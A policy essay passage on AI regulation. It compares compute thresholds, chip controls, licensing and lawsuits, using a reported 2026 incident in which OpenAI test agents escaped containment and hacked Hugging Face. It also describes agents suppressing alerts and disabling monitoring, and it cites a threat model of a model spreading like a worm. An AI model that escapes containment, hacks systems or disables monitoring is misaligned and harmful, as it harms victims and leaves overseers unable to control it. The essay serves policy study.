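Checking very large training runs in advance is feasible because few organisations can afford them. Suppose 100 runs a year cross the legal limit, and reviewing each costs $20 million in delay and paperwork, for a total of $2 billion. If the reviews reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 to 0.5 per cent, they reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, which is more than they cost. If they reduce the chance from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, they save only $1 billion, which is less than they cost. The case for licensing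 therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well.

### A dangerous model that needs little compute

A small biological model may call for prevention even though compute controls are a poor way to provide it. If someone used such a model to design a new pathogen, neither damages nor a recall would be much use. The harm could far exceed a laboratory's assets, and investigators might never trace the outbreak to the model.

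But these models can take very little compute to train. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of California's threshold. By the calculation used for larger runs, 100 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in 29 days. That many chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning and fall far below the roughly 750 at which the November cloud rule applies.

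President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried to deal with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a rule is hard to enforce through cloud providers because they can't currently see what data their customers use. Applying the lower threshold to every model would avoid that problem but cover many harmless ones. Training Covenant-72B, an ordinary language model that volunteers trained over the internet, took five times as many operations as that threshold.

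Prevention would have to come from elsewhere. Research institutions can restrict access to the most dangerous biological data, and developers can keep the weights of risky models private. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests. Like chip controls, this screening stops the shipment of a physical product, but it works however little compute the model needed.

### Losing control during a test

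A model that escapes its developer's control is the hardest case for punishment. Penalties can make a developer more careful beforehand, but they can't stop a system that no longer follows the developer's instructions. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that a future model might spread through computer networks like a worm. They added that this could happen before a company released the model, and might be worse then because the model could more easily reach private code and its own weights.

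During a test in July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped an environment meant to be isolated and hacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack (August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

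The agents ran on experimental models, so a rule that applied only to released models would not have covered them. Refusing to sell chips to rule-breakers wouldn't have helped either, unless OpenAI had already broken a rule. The most relevant prevention would have been a requirement to contain and monitor such tests, enforced by an inspector or a reporting duty.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that there was time to act. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models in testing and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

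### What a lawsuit can do after the harm

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, almost four months after the company disclosed the attack. He argues that its promises about safety were deceptive and that its practices are a public nuisance, which in California law can include conduct that endangers the public. He wants a judge to impose civil penalties, make OpenAI change its practices and take away any profits from the risky ones. Boone quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

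Hugging Face, the direct victim, has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for complete records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power (TechSpot, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). LASST, an AI safety group, later sued OpenAI (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI sued over AI agents' alleged hack of Hugging Face*). It asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the claim without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

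If private victims prefer a deal, the threat of liability depends on outsiders and public officials. California's lawsuit shows that officials may sue, but it followed a spectacular and widely reported attack, and smaller incidents may never reach a court.

OpenAI could probably pay for this harm if it is anywhere near $100 million. But similar failures of containment could have led the agents to a hospital's computers, or nowhere at all. A penalty based on harm would therefore depend partly on luck, while a penalty for poor containment would be the same in each case.

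The order Bonta wants would also be preventive, because it would change how OpenAI runs its next tests. It would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would learn more about what courts expect of them, which would reduce the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues describe.

Liability may also discourage companies from reporting problems. Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer. A law could counter this by requiring companies to report such incidents and punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself. A coalition that includes Pennsylvania's attorney general is already demanding more openness from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

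### The case against prevention

Opponents of prevention can argue from Shavell's own factors. Regulators usually know less about a model than its developer does, and they can infer little from compute about what the model will be able to do, so they will stop some useful projects and approve some dangerous ones.

The attack on Hugging Face weakens this objection, because OpenAI also knew too little about what its agents were doing. If developers can't predict or observe their own systems, there is less reason to leave the precautions to them. A regulator wouldn't necessarily do better. When neither side knows enough, it matters more whether a mistake can be corrected, since a developer can start a delayed run later but nobody can recall a published model.

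Lost benefits are a more serious drawback. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy makes up 10 per cent of US output, and accept that it has thrived largely because people can use computers without asking permission. A rule that affects only a few very large companies today may soon affect many more. A developer whose largest run takes 10^24 operations will pass 10^26 in less than three years if its runs grow fivefold a year.

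They respond by proposing narrow controls. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so rules on these chips would leave almost all computing alone. The share has probably grown since, but the rules would still have little effect on ordinary users. They could still burden AI start-ups and researchers, who need these chips. Raising the threshold as training runs grow would exempt many of them, but a model doesn't become less dangerous because others are larger.

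Prevention also gives someone the power to decide who may build advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues warn that large companies could turn the rules against competitors and that governments could use control over compute to suppress dissent. They recommend public consultation on new rules, review by courts and regular public reports. But a company that built a vastly superior AI without oversight might gain more power than a licensing office would have. Which danger is greater depends on how capable the models become and how far one developer can get ahead.

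Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the prospect of AI that automates AI research, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

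Resilience has a big advantage over compute controls because it doesn't require anyone to find the violator first. A hospital with good backups and up-to-date software is safer from every attacker, including one with a small model on a single server. Resilience can also make liability more effective. Suppose an attack would cause $1 billion of harm and the developer has assets of $200 million. If better backups cut the harm to $150 million, the developer can pay for all of it, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it much more reason to be careful.

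The July attack partly supports both sides. Hugging Face was the one to alert OpenAI, so a victim's own defences can matter more than the developer's monitoring. But the agents needed only days, and they didn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. The argument about slow social change applies better to effects on jobs or education than to a system that attacks on its own. No backup would help if people permanently lost control of AI.

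Preventing some training runs can also give society time to become more resilient. Sastry and colleagues expect algorithms and chips to keep improving until many dangerous abilities no longer require compute that anyone can control. They therefore want society to use the most powerful models to build defences while control is still possible. Prevention achieves much less if governments don't use the time it gives them.

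### How the two routes combine

A ban on chips needs penalties, because otherwise a refused buyer can try again. Suppose Marram has a 30 per cent chance of getting a cluster each time it applies under a false name. If refusals carry no penalty, five independent attempts give it an 83 per cent chance of success. If the authority prosecutes the people behind the first false application and bars them from buying chips, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Sellers and cloud providers need to face a similar threat.

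Detecting a violation can also lead directly to denying the violator computing power. If an inspector finds Marram's unlicensed run on day 60 of 145, the cloud provider can disconnect the company the same day, while a court may take years to impose a fine. The records the provider kept for its checks can then serve as evidence in court.

When penalties work well, an authority can relax some of its screening. In the hypothetical cloud market with 10,000 customers, about 15 per cent of refusals were correct when every customer was screened. If heavy penalties deter 80 of the 100 violators, the same screening flags 18 violators and 499 innocent customers, so only 3.5 per cent of refusals are correct. For a rule against minor violations, turning away so many honest customers would no longer be worthwhile.

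But penalties don't deter the remaining 20 violators. They may have no assets to lose, feel sure that nobody will catch them, or value the model more than anything a court could take. If one of them could cause a catastrophe, the authority has to keep screening the largest customers, even though almost everyone it stops will be innocent.
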